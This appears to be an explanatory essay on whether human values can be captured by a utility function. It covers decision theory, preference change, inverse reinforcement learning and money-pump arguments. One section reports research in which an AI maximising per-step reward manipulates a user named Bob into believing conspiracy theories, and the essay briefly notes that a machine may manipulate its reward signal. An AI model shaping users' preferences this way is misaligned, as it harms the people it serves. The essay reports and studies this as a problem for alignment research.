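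Such trades are strong evidence that values of different kinds can sometimes be compared. Chang agrees that we can nearly always compare a very poor example of one thing with an excellent example of another, as with Talentlessi and Mozart. But the trades don't show that every pair of options can be ranked. The department's two decisions are consistent with any price per life saved between $4 million and $20 million, and its officials may have no view about a barrier costing $10 million per life saved.

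They could find out by forcing themselves to choose. If the woman has to answer both offers by Friday, she will take one job, and an economist who defines preference as choice will say that she preferred it. On this definition, preferences are almost automatically complete, because doing nothing also counts as a choice. But the other axioms are harder to satisfy. Someone who hasn't ranked music and law might choose law over better-paid music on one occasion and music over law on another. Since she also chooses better-paid music over music, her choices form a circle. Philosophers dispute whether this exposes her to exploitation.

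She might instead decide once and stick to it. Chang argues that when two options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so give herself a reason to keep choosing it. A single utility function could then fit all her later choices, but it would represent a preference she created by choosing, so she could not have used it to decide on Thursday.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two empirical papers, from 2019 and 2023, as evidence that some people's preferences really are incomplete. They also accept that people are usually willing to put their values on one scale within a particular context, and that a utility function can at best approximate what people prefer overall. The approximation gets worse as the gaps in a person's preferences get wider. If the woman's weights ran only from 0.45 to 0.55, she still couldn't rank the original two jobs, but the raise would put music ahead of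 law at every weight. A single function would then mislead her only about close calls. If she thought any weight from 0 to 1 was reasonable, a single function would settle nearly every choice between fulfilment and security, even though she had no grounds for settling them that way.

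## What would a person's utility function be about, and would it stay the same?

The holiday and career examples had few enough options to score by hand. A utility function for everything a person values would need an input that covers anything she might care about. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't specify that input, and each obvious candidate has a problem.

### What should the numbers attach to?

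Economists often assign utilities to goods, but a good's value depends on the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a person choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better for her on a hot day than on a cold one, so "lemonade" has no single utility. We could score "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" separately, but its value might also depend on whether she shares it with a friend who loves lemonade or one who loves cocoa. Each description must therefore include everything that matters to her.

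Longer descriptions of outcomes cause trouble for Savage's theorem. In his theory, a person is uncertain about the state of the world, such as the weather, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. The theorem requires her to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. If "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, she has to rank an act that gives her "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Nobody could perform this act, and it is hard to see how anyone could have a preference about it.

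A utility function could also be defined over a person's experiences, but it would then assign the same utility to a real scientific discovery and an illusory one that felt the same. Yudkowsky said he would refuse the illusory one. Similarly, a father who wants his daughter to be safe would not get what he wants from convincing fake messages from her.

States of the world include the daughter's safety whether or not he learns of it. But a state at one moment doesn't include how it came about. Suppose one person earned her house and another stole hers, and no trace of the theft remains. The two final states could be alike, but many people would still care that one of the houses was stolen.

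A history, meaning a complete record of everything that happens over time, includes the theft. But nobody can imagine a whole history, let alone score one. And because a history includes the person's own actions, whatever the person does will fit some function of histories. If a history is written as a list of particle movements, the function would also have to include a way to determine from those movements whether anyone was happy or honest.

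### Utilities for complete worlds

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, criticises a view that he calls reductive utility. It makes three claims about a rational agent:

- The agent's beliefs are about worlds, and each world is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
- A function that gives each world a number represents the agent's preferences.
- The function is computable, so a program could calculate the utility of any world to any desired precision.

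The first two claims imply that everything of value follows from the physical facts. If a person cares about beauty and consciousness, her utility function must include a way to detect both in a description of quarks. She also can't be uncertain about a world's value once she knows all the physical facts. This view doesn't fit someone who knows everything about an octopus's nervous system and still wonders how much its pain matters.

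Demski gives a counterexample to the third claim, which may seem harmless because an agent apparently can't use a utility function it can't calculate. In his example, a person can press a button on any day. She gets 10 if she ever presses it and −10 if she never does. A program to calculate her utility would have to read a record of her days, with a 0 for each day without a press and a 1 for the day she presses, and print her utility to within 1.

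In the world where she never presses the button, the program has to print a number between −11 and −9 after reading finitely many days, say the first thousand. In a world where she first presses the button on day 1,001, the program reads the same thousand zeros and prints the same number, but the correct answer is 10. The same argument applies to any other program, so the function is not computable.

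A defender of reductive utility can respond by ruling out such preferences. If the advantage of pressing the button over never pressing it shrank by 1% each day, the function would become computable. After about 300 days without a press, the program could safely print −10, because a later press would add less than 1 to the utility. But this gives the person an impatience that she may not have. Someone who wants humanity never to die out, and would mind a later extinction no less than an earlier one, has a preference with the same structure as the one about the original button.

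### Valuing propositions directly

Demski prefers the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published it in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for it. In this framework, a person assigns probabilities and values to propositions, such as "it rains on Saturday". An action is a proposition that she can make true.

The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if it were true. For two propositions p and q that cannot both be true, this means

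V(p or q) = [P(p)V(p) + P(q)V(q)] / [P(p) + P(q)].

Let p be "I go to the beach and it is sunny", with a probability of 0.2 and a value of 10. Let q be "I go to the beach and it isn't sunny", with a probability of 0.3 and a value of 0. Going to the beach means that one or the other is true, so its value is

(0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 2 / 0.5 = 4.

The 0.5 is her probability that she will go to the beach, which seems odd if she is still deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that Levi thought such probabilities had no sensible interpretation, while Joyce and Rabinowicz defended them as meaningful and often necessary for deliberation. The probability of going doesn't affect the answer in this example. If we halve both numbers, to 0.1 and 0.15, the value is still 4.

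A person doesn't have to know the utility of any complete world. She could divide a sunny day at the beach into days with and without friends, then divide those again, and Bolker's theorem assumes the divisions never end. Her values have to fit the averaging rule, but she doesn't have to calculate the values of broad propositions from those of narrower ones. She also ranks only propositions she considers possible, so on a cold day she can ignore the prospect of drinking lemonade in hot weather.

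The button becomes easier to handle too. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will never press it, a 45% chance that she will press it on the first day, a 22.5% chance for the second day, and so on, halving each time. Her expected value starts at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If she still hasn't pressed the button, it falls to about 6.4 after one day, 0.6 after three, and −5.6 after five. She can calculate this without inspecting an infinite future and see that she should press the button now.

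Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have "expectations on propositions". People do seem to judge a beach trip without first judging universes that contain it. But Bolker's theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it doesn't apply to the woman who can't rank music against law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person's preferences can satisfy all the theorem's conditions without determining their probabilities or values. Two sets of probabilities can fit the same preferences but differ on which of two events is more likely.

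In a review under Demski's post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that the choice of inputs is a real problem, but thought the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offered at best a hint of a solution. In her view, a full solution would have to explain what language the propositions are in and how observations change their values. She pointed to her own approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps a utility function but replaces ordinary expected values, and acknowledged that it has caveats too.

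Kosoy also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utilities, or that the framework handles them as easily as the button example implies. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can simulate each day, but no program can calculate, to any desired precision, the probability that the button ever gets pressed. Demski's example was easy because he started with the probability that the button never gets pressed. He hoped that logical induction, a theory that lets an agent revise its estimates as it reasons, would cover the harder cases, but Kosoy was not convinced.

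In a later reply, Demski conceded that he had combined separate points into a false dichotomy. A person could reject complete worlds as inputs to a utility function without having uncomputable preferences. The argument about inputs matters more for a model of human values because it applies to ordinary concerns such as friendship and beauty.

### When the picture of the world changes

Even if a person settled on a set of inputs, she might later stop believing that some of them exist. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of a machine that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to quantum physics, its new ontology, or model of what exists, may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the goal may no longer have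 a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, which stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside the machine. A reward signal is only a proxy for what they want, and the machine may learn to manipulate it.

He instead tries to translate the old goal into the new model. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five. A program looks for the translation between the old and new positions that makes the two models' predictions about movements and observations match as closely as possible. In the best result from ten runs, the new right end matched the old one, so the agent still wanted to go to the right end.

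The new middle position had no clear match, and the program assigned it to the old second and third positions with a probability of about one half each. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, with a utility of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the new middle position would have received about 0.5 and the new fourth position 1. These numbers follow from the translation, but nothing else in the original goal supports them. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

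People go through similar changes. A woman who wants to make her dead father proud may stop believing in an afterlife. She might then decide that she wants to live as he would have wished, or that nothing is left of her goal. Her old values may not determine which response is right. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, values that don't depend on the changed theory can stay the same, so a new account of atoms need not affect a preference about friendship. But the framework doesn't determine how she should respond when she stops believing in the thing she valued.

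### When the person changes

A person can also come to want different things without changing their picture of the world. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what someone values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew asks which values a person should use to make a decision that might change those values, such as whether to adopt a child.

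Suppose that a woman doesn't want a child now but knows that she would be glad of one if she became a parent. Her utilities might look like this:

| Option | Her values now | Her values as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 8 | 2 |
| Child | 3 | 9 |

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. In a project summary for the University of Bristol, he compares combining the selves' utilities to combining climate scientists' judgments about future sea levels, and proposes a weighted average. Suppose a woman assigns remaining childless a utility of 8 and having a child a utility of 3, but as a parent she would assign them 2 and 9. If her present values have weight w and her values as a parent have weight 1 − w, remaining childless scores 8w + 2(1 − w) and having a child scores 3w + 9(1 − w). By this average, she should remain childless if w is above 7/12, or about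 0.58.

The average also assumes that the selves' scales are comparable, although each has its own unit, as two people's scales do. If we multiply the parent's numbers by 10, the woman should remain childless only if w is above about 0.93. Pettigrew's method therefore needs a way to compare how strongly a person's past, present and future selves prefer things, as well as a reason for the weights.

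Waiting to see whether the later self approves doesn't solve the problem. Cass Sunstein and Paul raised this concern about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Pettigrew explains that if a nudge leads someone into a transformative experience, she may later judge the nudge legitimate only because the experience changed her values.

It can also be hard to tell whether someone's values have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the cases twice in each session and across sessions, over up to two weeks. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, answers to the same case changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

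Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to change their answers at random. An AI trained on their answers should arguably follow a considered change of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness. Simple models predicted answers less well for people whose choices were unstable, but a changed answer alone isn't enough to tell whether someone reconsidered or was tired.

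### Values that a machine can influence

The choice between a person's earlier and later values becomes more serious when someone else can cause the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an AI system whose actions affect the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. They represent a person's preferences at a given time by a reward function, which scores each step of what happens.

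In their main example, an AI can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing at each step. Bob initially scores a conspiracy theory at −100 and doing nothing at 10. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then scores the next at 100. Over three steps, doing nothing totals 30, while showing him a conspiracy theory every time totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

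Using Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but only if the AI meets him before he becomes a believer. If he already believes, the AI will keep him that way and try to convert him back if he changes his mind. Initial preferences can also trap someone in a life he dislikes. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An AI that followed his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it.

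Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either allows objectionable influence or makes the AI too cautious. Their own most careful rule permits a plan only if the person wouldn't consider it worse than doing nothing under any preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, this rule prevents the AI from doing anything. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that when a system aims only to satisfy expressed preferences, its success doesn't show whether it respects people's choices or shapes what they want.

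### Could one larger function include all the changes?

A defender of utility functions can reply that we fixed the lemonade example by adding the weather to the outcome, so we could fix these cases by adding the person's values. "Having a child and being glad of it" would then have a different utility from "having a child and regretting it", and one larger function could stay the same for life. In his 2017 draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew discusses a solution of this type, which assumes an underlying "ur-utility", but he prefers to average the selves' values.

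Carroll and colleagues prove that someone who has decided how to score whole histories can always build a larger function. The construction adds the history so far to the description of each state, gives a reward of 0 at every step before the last, and gives the history's entire score at the last step. An AI that maximises this reward also maximises the chosen scores. But the construction begins with those scores, so it can't help anyone choose them.

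The woman deciding about a child faces the same difficulty. Her larger function would have to include w, or some other rule for settling the disagreement between her present and future selves. If her present self chooses the weight, she can set it to 1, which repeats the preference she already has, while the future parent can set it to 0 if the choice is hers. She could appeal to a deeper preference about how much each self should count, but parenthood might change that preference too.

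A person might instead defer to an idealised version of herself. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues object that giving the idealised self authority is already a value judgment, and that nobody can reach that ideal state to report what they would want.

A designer can't obtain the weights from the preferences alone either. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but after exercising, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories, so any rule that uses only those scores must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of the nudge and object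 to the conspiracy theories. To tell the cases apart, the designer has to judge which changes are good for a person or which kinds of influence are legitimate.

Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that helping people is hopeless. Friends and teachers often influence one another's values in ways that everyone involved finds acceptable, and they do so without a function that ranks every possible life. An AI assistant might also learn to make acceptable trade-offs, even if no single standard determines which one is optimal.

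## Can a person's utility function be worked out from behaviour?

An observer might be able to infer a person's utility function from what she does, even if nobody can write it down in advance. Economists infer preferences from purchases, and AI researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates the reward function behind a person's actions by observing them. In Allais's problem, no utility function over the prizes fitted the popular choices. But if a utility function can depend on whole histories, too many functions fit.

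### A function that fits any behaviour

Suppose we give a utility of 1 to every history in which a person does what she would in fact do in each situation, and 0 to every other history. Then whatever she does maximises her utility. An early draft of Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) used this construction to explain why utility maximisers as a class have no characteristic behaviour, though a later version left it out.

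The construction works even for someone whose choices go in a circle. Suppose she takes A when the alternative is B, B when the alternative is C, and C when the alternative is A. No utilities for A, B and C fit these choices. But if we count "A when the alternative was B" as a separate outcome, and do the same for the other choices, we can give a utility of 1 to each of the three outcomes she chooses and 0 to the three she rejects.

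Some people on LessWrong took this as proof that humans have utility functions. They argued that every agent a computer could simulate has one, even if it is hard to write down. A critic called the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the story of a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. An observer can't fill in the 1s without already knowing what the person will do, so the function can't be used to predict it. A machine that used the function to imitate her would have to simulate her to find out what she would do, label that action 1, and then choose the action with the highest label. The last two steps make no difference to what the machine does. The same method would give a rock a utility function, with 1 for lying still and 0 for leaping into the air.

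One defender replied that a framework covering every agent lets us compare very different agents. But this construction assigns a utility of 1 to whatever each agent does, which leaves nothing to compare.

A utility function over fewer things can be much more useful. Suppose someone has a stable ranking of ten drinks, with no ties. There are 45 possible pairs, but an observer who picks pairs well can work out the whole ranking by seeing her choose from at most 25 of them. He can then predict her choices from the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 20, and her actual choices could prove him wrong.

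### How finely may we describe outcomes?

When someone's choices seem to violate the axioms, defenders of the theory often make a milder version of the same move and say that we described the outcomes too coarsely.

In Allais's problem, a person who turns down a certain 100 million francs and wins nothing may feel much worse than someone who never had a sure fortune to turn down. Suppose we count "nothing, after giving up a certain 100 million" as a separate outcome with a utility of −2. Ordinary nothing gets 0, 100 million gets 1 and 500 million gets 1.2. The expected utilities are then

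- A: 1
- B: 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99
- C: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11
- D: 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12

The popular choices, A and D, now maximise expected utility.

Such distinctions are sometimes reasonable. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down a mountaineering trip. His preferences look circular only if staying at home is a single outcome. If staying at home after turning down the mountains counts as a separate outcome, he can rank it last, below staying at home otherwise, Rome and mountaineering, in that order.

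If our descriptions are fine enough to allow every such distinction, however, no choices could violate the axioms, so the theory makes no predictions. It does make predictions when we use coarse descriptions, such as amounts of money, but these are false of many people.

Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice can meet this test by pointing to cowardice. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea can't show that her preferences are consistent just by saying that tea instead of coffee is a different outcome from tea instead of water, because she would also need a reason to care about the difference.

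With this limit, the theory again rules out some choices, but an observer can't apply the limit by watching choices alone. Whether the Allais choices break the independence axiom now depends on whether it is rational to mind having given up a guaranteed fortune, which is disputed. We can't settle this by asking whether the person does mind, because then every apparent violation could be explained by saying that she cares about one more distinction.

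Describing outcomes in fine detail also brings back the problem of impossible options, because some lotteries would have to offer "nothing, after giving up a guaranteed 100 million" to a person who never had a guaranteed 100 million to give up.

### One behaviour, several possible goals

Even if we agree on how to describe outcomes, a person's behaviour depends on how she chooses as well as on what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents what she wants as a reward function, R, and how she chooses as a planner, p. The planner, which includes all her biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both R and p from it.

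Suppose a woman can have tea or coffee each morning, and always takes tea. At least three descriptions fit.

| Description | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | The highest reward | Tea |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | The lowest reward | Tea |
| Habit, with no goals | 0 | 0 | Always tea | Tea |

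The descriptions predict the same behaviour, but how we should help her depends on which one is true. If she is rational, we should bring her tea. If she is anti-rational, coffee would be better for her, although she would never choose it. If she has no goals, it doesn't matter what we bring.

Watching her in more situations doesn't help. If we add water to the menu, the drink with the highest reward under R is still the one with the lowest reward under −R. Even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the descriptions still fit equally well. Any reward function fits any policy, because we can always pair the reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy.

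Other ambiguities are less serious. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Sometimes an observer has too few examples. A woman who walks past a café to a station might want to reach the station or to avoid the café, but we could find out by watching what she does when the café moves. If she chooses rationally, watching her in enough different situations can settle what she wants. The ambiguity between R and −R remains because we don't know whether she chooses rationally.

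The loss from not knowing a person's reward function can be large. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and a machine has to choose the woman's drink. If it always serves tea and her rewards are −1 for tea and 1 for coffee, it loses 2 compared with the best choice, which is the largest possible loss. If it flips a coin, it gets 0 on average, so it loses 1. No strategy guarantees a smaller average loss, because every strategy serves one of the drinks at least half the time, and that may be the one she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that generalises this result. For any policy, some reward function makes the machine's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

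Scientists also face theories with identical predictions, but they can often ignore the problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions, so an engineer could use either. But a helper can't ignore the difference between R and −R, because serving tea would satisfy one and frustrate the other.

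### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

The anti-rational description looks contrived, so an obvious response is to prefer simpler explanations. A participant in the LessWrong debate hoped this would rule out the sharpshooter functions, because people mostly act for understandable purposes.

Armstrong and Mindermann test the idea by measuring simplicity as Yudkowsky did, by the length of the shortest program. If a planner and a reward function fit a person, applying the planner to the reward function produces her policy. Adding a short instruction to do this turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy.

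We can also start with a program for the policy and add a short instruction to get a planner and a reward. One such instruction produces a planner that always follows the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything. Another produces a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. This reward is the sharpshooter function again. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives a third pair.

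Suppose the shortest program for a woman's policy is a million bits long, and each of the short instructions takes 100 bits. Then every pair that fits her behaviour takes at least 999,900 bits, while the habit and the sharpshooter function each take at most 1,000,100. Even a sensible explanation of her behaviour can therefore be at most 200 bits shorter than either of them.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex. It has to separate her goals from her mistakes, so it must contain detailed information about when and how badly she errs. Their example is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence people's judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's goals would have to specify how much of each price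 was due to bias.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented Allais's problem in 1974, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a sensible explanation has to take a side in such disputes, it contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture, and it may be wrong. If a few goals and a few typical errors generate most of what a person does, the sensible pair could be among the shortest. But the other pairs would be about as short. The habit description could use the same program that generates her policy from her goals, with one more short instruction. Reversing both her goals and her way of choosing would add little more than two minus signs.

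The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program. Anyone who chose a language to favour the sensible pair would already need to know which pair that was.

### Assumptions about mistakes

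People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They recommend looking for a small set of such assumptions and inferring the rest from data.

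Many programs assume that people are noisily rational, so that they usually choose the better option and make small mistakes more often than large ones. For tea and coffee, the usual formula is

P(tea) = e^(βR(tea)) / [e^(βR(tea)) + e^(βR(coffee))].

The number β measures how reliably she chooses by her rewards. If β is 1 and tea is worth 1 more than coffee, she takes tea about 73% of the time. The formula depends only on β multiplied by the difference in reward, so she would take tea equally often if β were 2 and tea were worth only 0.5 more, or if β were −1 and coffee were worth 1 more. Researchers rule out the last explanation by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption but isn't derived from her choices.

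Many mistakes are also systematic, so a model that treats them as random can infer the wrong preferences. A woman who sincerely wants to quit smoking may still light a cigarette nine times out of ten when she has the chance. With β set at 1, the formula implies that smoking is worth about 2.2 more to her than not smoking, and watching her for another year would only strengthen that conclusion. In papers from 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues dealt with specific errors of this sort by including them in the planner, inferring people's preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. A program of this type might infer that the smoker wants to quit, provided its designer had allowed for the right bias.

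Asking her what she wants gives us another piece of behaviour to interpret. An observer who treats her smoking as evidence of what she wants could treat her talk of quitting as a habit. To use her answer, we have to assume that people's sincere statements about their goals are usually a better guide to what they want than some of their actions. Most of us accept this about smokers, but less readily about someone who says he never cared about a job he has just failed to get.

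Another approach is to restrict the functions an observer may use. Requiring utility to depend only on the drink rules out the sharpshooter function for circular choices, but not −R, which also depends only on the drink. To rule out −R, we need an assumption about which outcomes the person prefers. The budget experiment with Dutch adults, for example, considered only functions that favour more money over less. This is safe enough for small cash prizes, but we have no equally safe assumption about how much a person should value solitude, risk or work.

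### When does a goal explain behaviour better than a mechanism?

The habit description also raises the possibility that a system has no goals worth inferring. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) propose a test for this in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device if we describe it by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if we describe it by a function that it optimises. We can describe every physical system either way, so they ask which description makes its behaviour more probable.

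The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newton's laws easily predict the parabola a falling stone follows, but a desire to reach the ground would not explain that path. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, picks its moves with a neural network that consists of a huge list of numbers, and it is much easier to describe the network as wanting to win than to describe it by those numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

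In their experiment, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it. As an agent, it tries to reach one of the balloons but may make mistakes. The two descriptions start with equal probability, and Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

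The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

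For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. The inefficient route still looks like an agent's, because a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to reach the blue balloon. On another path, the triangle set off for one balloon and then went to a different one. The model of an agent with a fixed goal fit this path worse than the device model, scoring 92.1 against 64.5 (lower is better), but the model of an agent that could change its goal fit much better, at 30.3.

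The test penalises sharpshooter functions when they are as long as the behaviour they describe. It doesn't solve the problem of reversed goals, because Orseau and colleagues listed four goals in advance, all of them to reach a balloon. They also note that using program length alone has a limit, because a device description can include a general program for simulating agents. The device description then exceeds the agent description by at most the length of that program. They suggest also counting the time a description takes to compute.

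In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a given utility function predicts a system's behaviour. For each level of expected utility the system could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices. The score is how much better this policy predicts those choices than a uniform guess does. If tea has a utility of 1 and coffee 0, someone who always takes tea scores 1 bit per choice, someone who takes tea 90% of the time scores about 0.53, and someone who chooses at random scores 0.

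The levels include low utilities as well as high ones, so a woman who always takes tea also scores 1 bit for the opposite function, which gives 1 to coffee and 0 to tea. The policy that achieves a utility of 0 on that function predicts her choices perfectly. The score shows that her choices are closely related to the difference between tea and coffee, but not which she wants.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many interacting agents. Orseau and colleagues would accept part of this, because they call their own probability subjective and expect it to vary with an observer's background knowledge. The answer need not be arbitrary, though. Observers who start with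 somewhat different odds would still agree about the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon, because evidence of 940 to 1 outweighs most initial disagreements. The woman's behaviour can't provide such evidence for R over −R, because both assign the same probability to everything she does.

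## Must a rational agent have a utility function?

An observer can't read a single utility function off a person's behaviour, and many people choose in ways that expected utility theory doesn't fit. A defender of the theory can accept both points and reply that these people are making a mistake. Defenders usually support this reply with a coherence argument, which is meant to show that someone who doesn't maximise expected utility will act against her own interests in some situation. The best-known coherence arguments use money pumps, which are series of trades that a person accepts one by one and that leave her with less than she had at the start.

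Each axiom needs its own pump, and some of the pumps are much more convincing than others.

### Circular preferences

Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. She would pay one cent to swap a fruit for one she prefers. She starts with an apple, and a trader offers her three swaps.

| Swap | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Cherry | 1 cent |
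| 2 | Cherry | Banana | 2 cents |
| 3 | Banana | Apple | 3 cents |

She has her apple back and is three cents poorer. If her preferences stay the same, the trader can start again, and a thousand rounds will cost her $30. Someone who ranked the three fruits would stop trading when she reached her favourite.

The pump works only if she judges each swap on its own. Suppose she knows which offers are coming, and that the trader will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can then work backwards from the last swap. She would accept the third swap, because she prefers an apple to a banana. Accepting the second would therefore leave her with an apple instead of a cherry, so she would refuse it. That makes the first swap a choice between keeping her apple and ending up with a cherry, which she prefers, so she pays one cent and keeps the cherry.

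Foresight doesn't protect her from every pump. In his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes one in which the person pays at the beginning. In a version with fruit, the woman can buy an apple for one cent or wait. If she waits, she can take a free banana or wait again. If she waits a second time, she can have either a cherry or an apple for free.

She knows that she would take the cherry at the end. Waiting a second time therefore means getting a cherry, and she prefers the banana. So waiting the first time means getting a banana, and she would rather pay a cent for an apple. She pays for an apple that she could have had free by waiting twice.

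She could still escape by deciding at the start to wait twice and take the apple, then sticking to her plan even though she would prefer the cherry when the time came. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can do this. Some say she can't, because a choice should depend only on what is still available. The same disagreement applies to the pumps for the other axioms.

### What counts as a loss?

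The fruit pump also assumes that paying to end up back where you started is bad. A commenter under *Against utility functions* questioned this with the example of a couple who undress to have sex and then get dressed again. They end up where they started and have used time and effort, but nobody thinks they have lost out, because they enjoyed what happened in between.

The commenter concluded that money pumps persuade us by making us think of money as the only thing the person cares about. A betting office does care about little besides money, so it should make sure that no customer can take its money through a cycle of trades. But most people don't value one resource above everything else, and the commenter thought that they had little reason to follow the axioms.

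Another commenter replied that the couple's preferences aren't circular. A robot car with the goal of driving as far as possible seeks fuel when its tank is empty but not when it is full, because its situation has changed while its goal has stayed the same. Similarly, a couple might want sex whenever they haven't had it for a day. Someone who keeps paying to swap an apple for an orange and back, without eating either, does have circular preferences, unless she makes the trades because she enjoys annoying the trader.

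Some cases are harder to classify, such as the commenters' example of a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in one. One commenter thought that he always wants both intimacy and freedom, and notices whichever he lacks. This commenter suggested asking him whether he is happy with his past switching, or whether he would take a pill to stop it. Another pointed out that the pill would keep him either single for life or with his current partner permanently, so he might sensibly refuse it even if the switching made him miserable.

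The couple's example shows that a circle of choices is a mistake only if the person would agree that it left her worse off by her own standards. The woman with the fruit probably would agree, since she got nothing for her three cents. A money pump can therefore give her a good reason to change her preferences, but that reason depends on her also wanting to keep her money.

### Does she have to rank every pair?

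The money-pump argument for completeness has to be different, because a person can leave options unranked without having circular preferences. The woman in the earlier example couldn't rank a career in law against one in music, even when the orchestra offered her an extra $1,000 a year. If she had the better-paid music offer, she might swap it for the law job, since she doesn't prefer the music offer to law. She might then swap the law job for the original music offer, since she doesn't prefer law to that offer either. She would end up with the same music career and $1,000 a year less.

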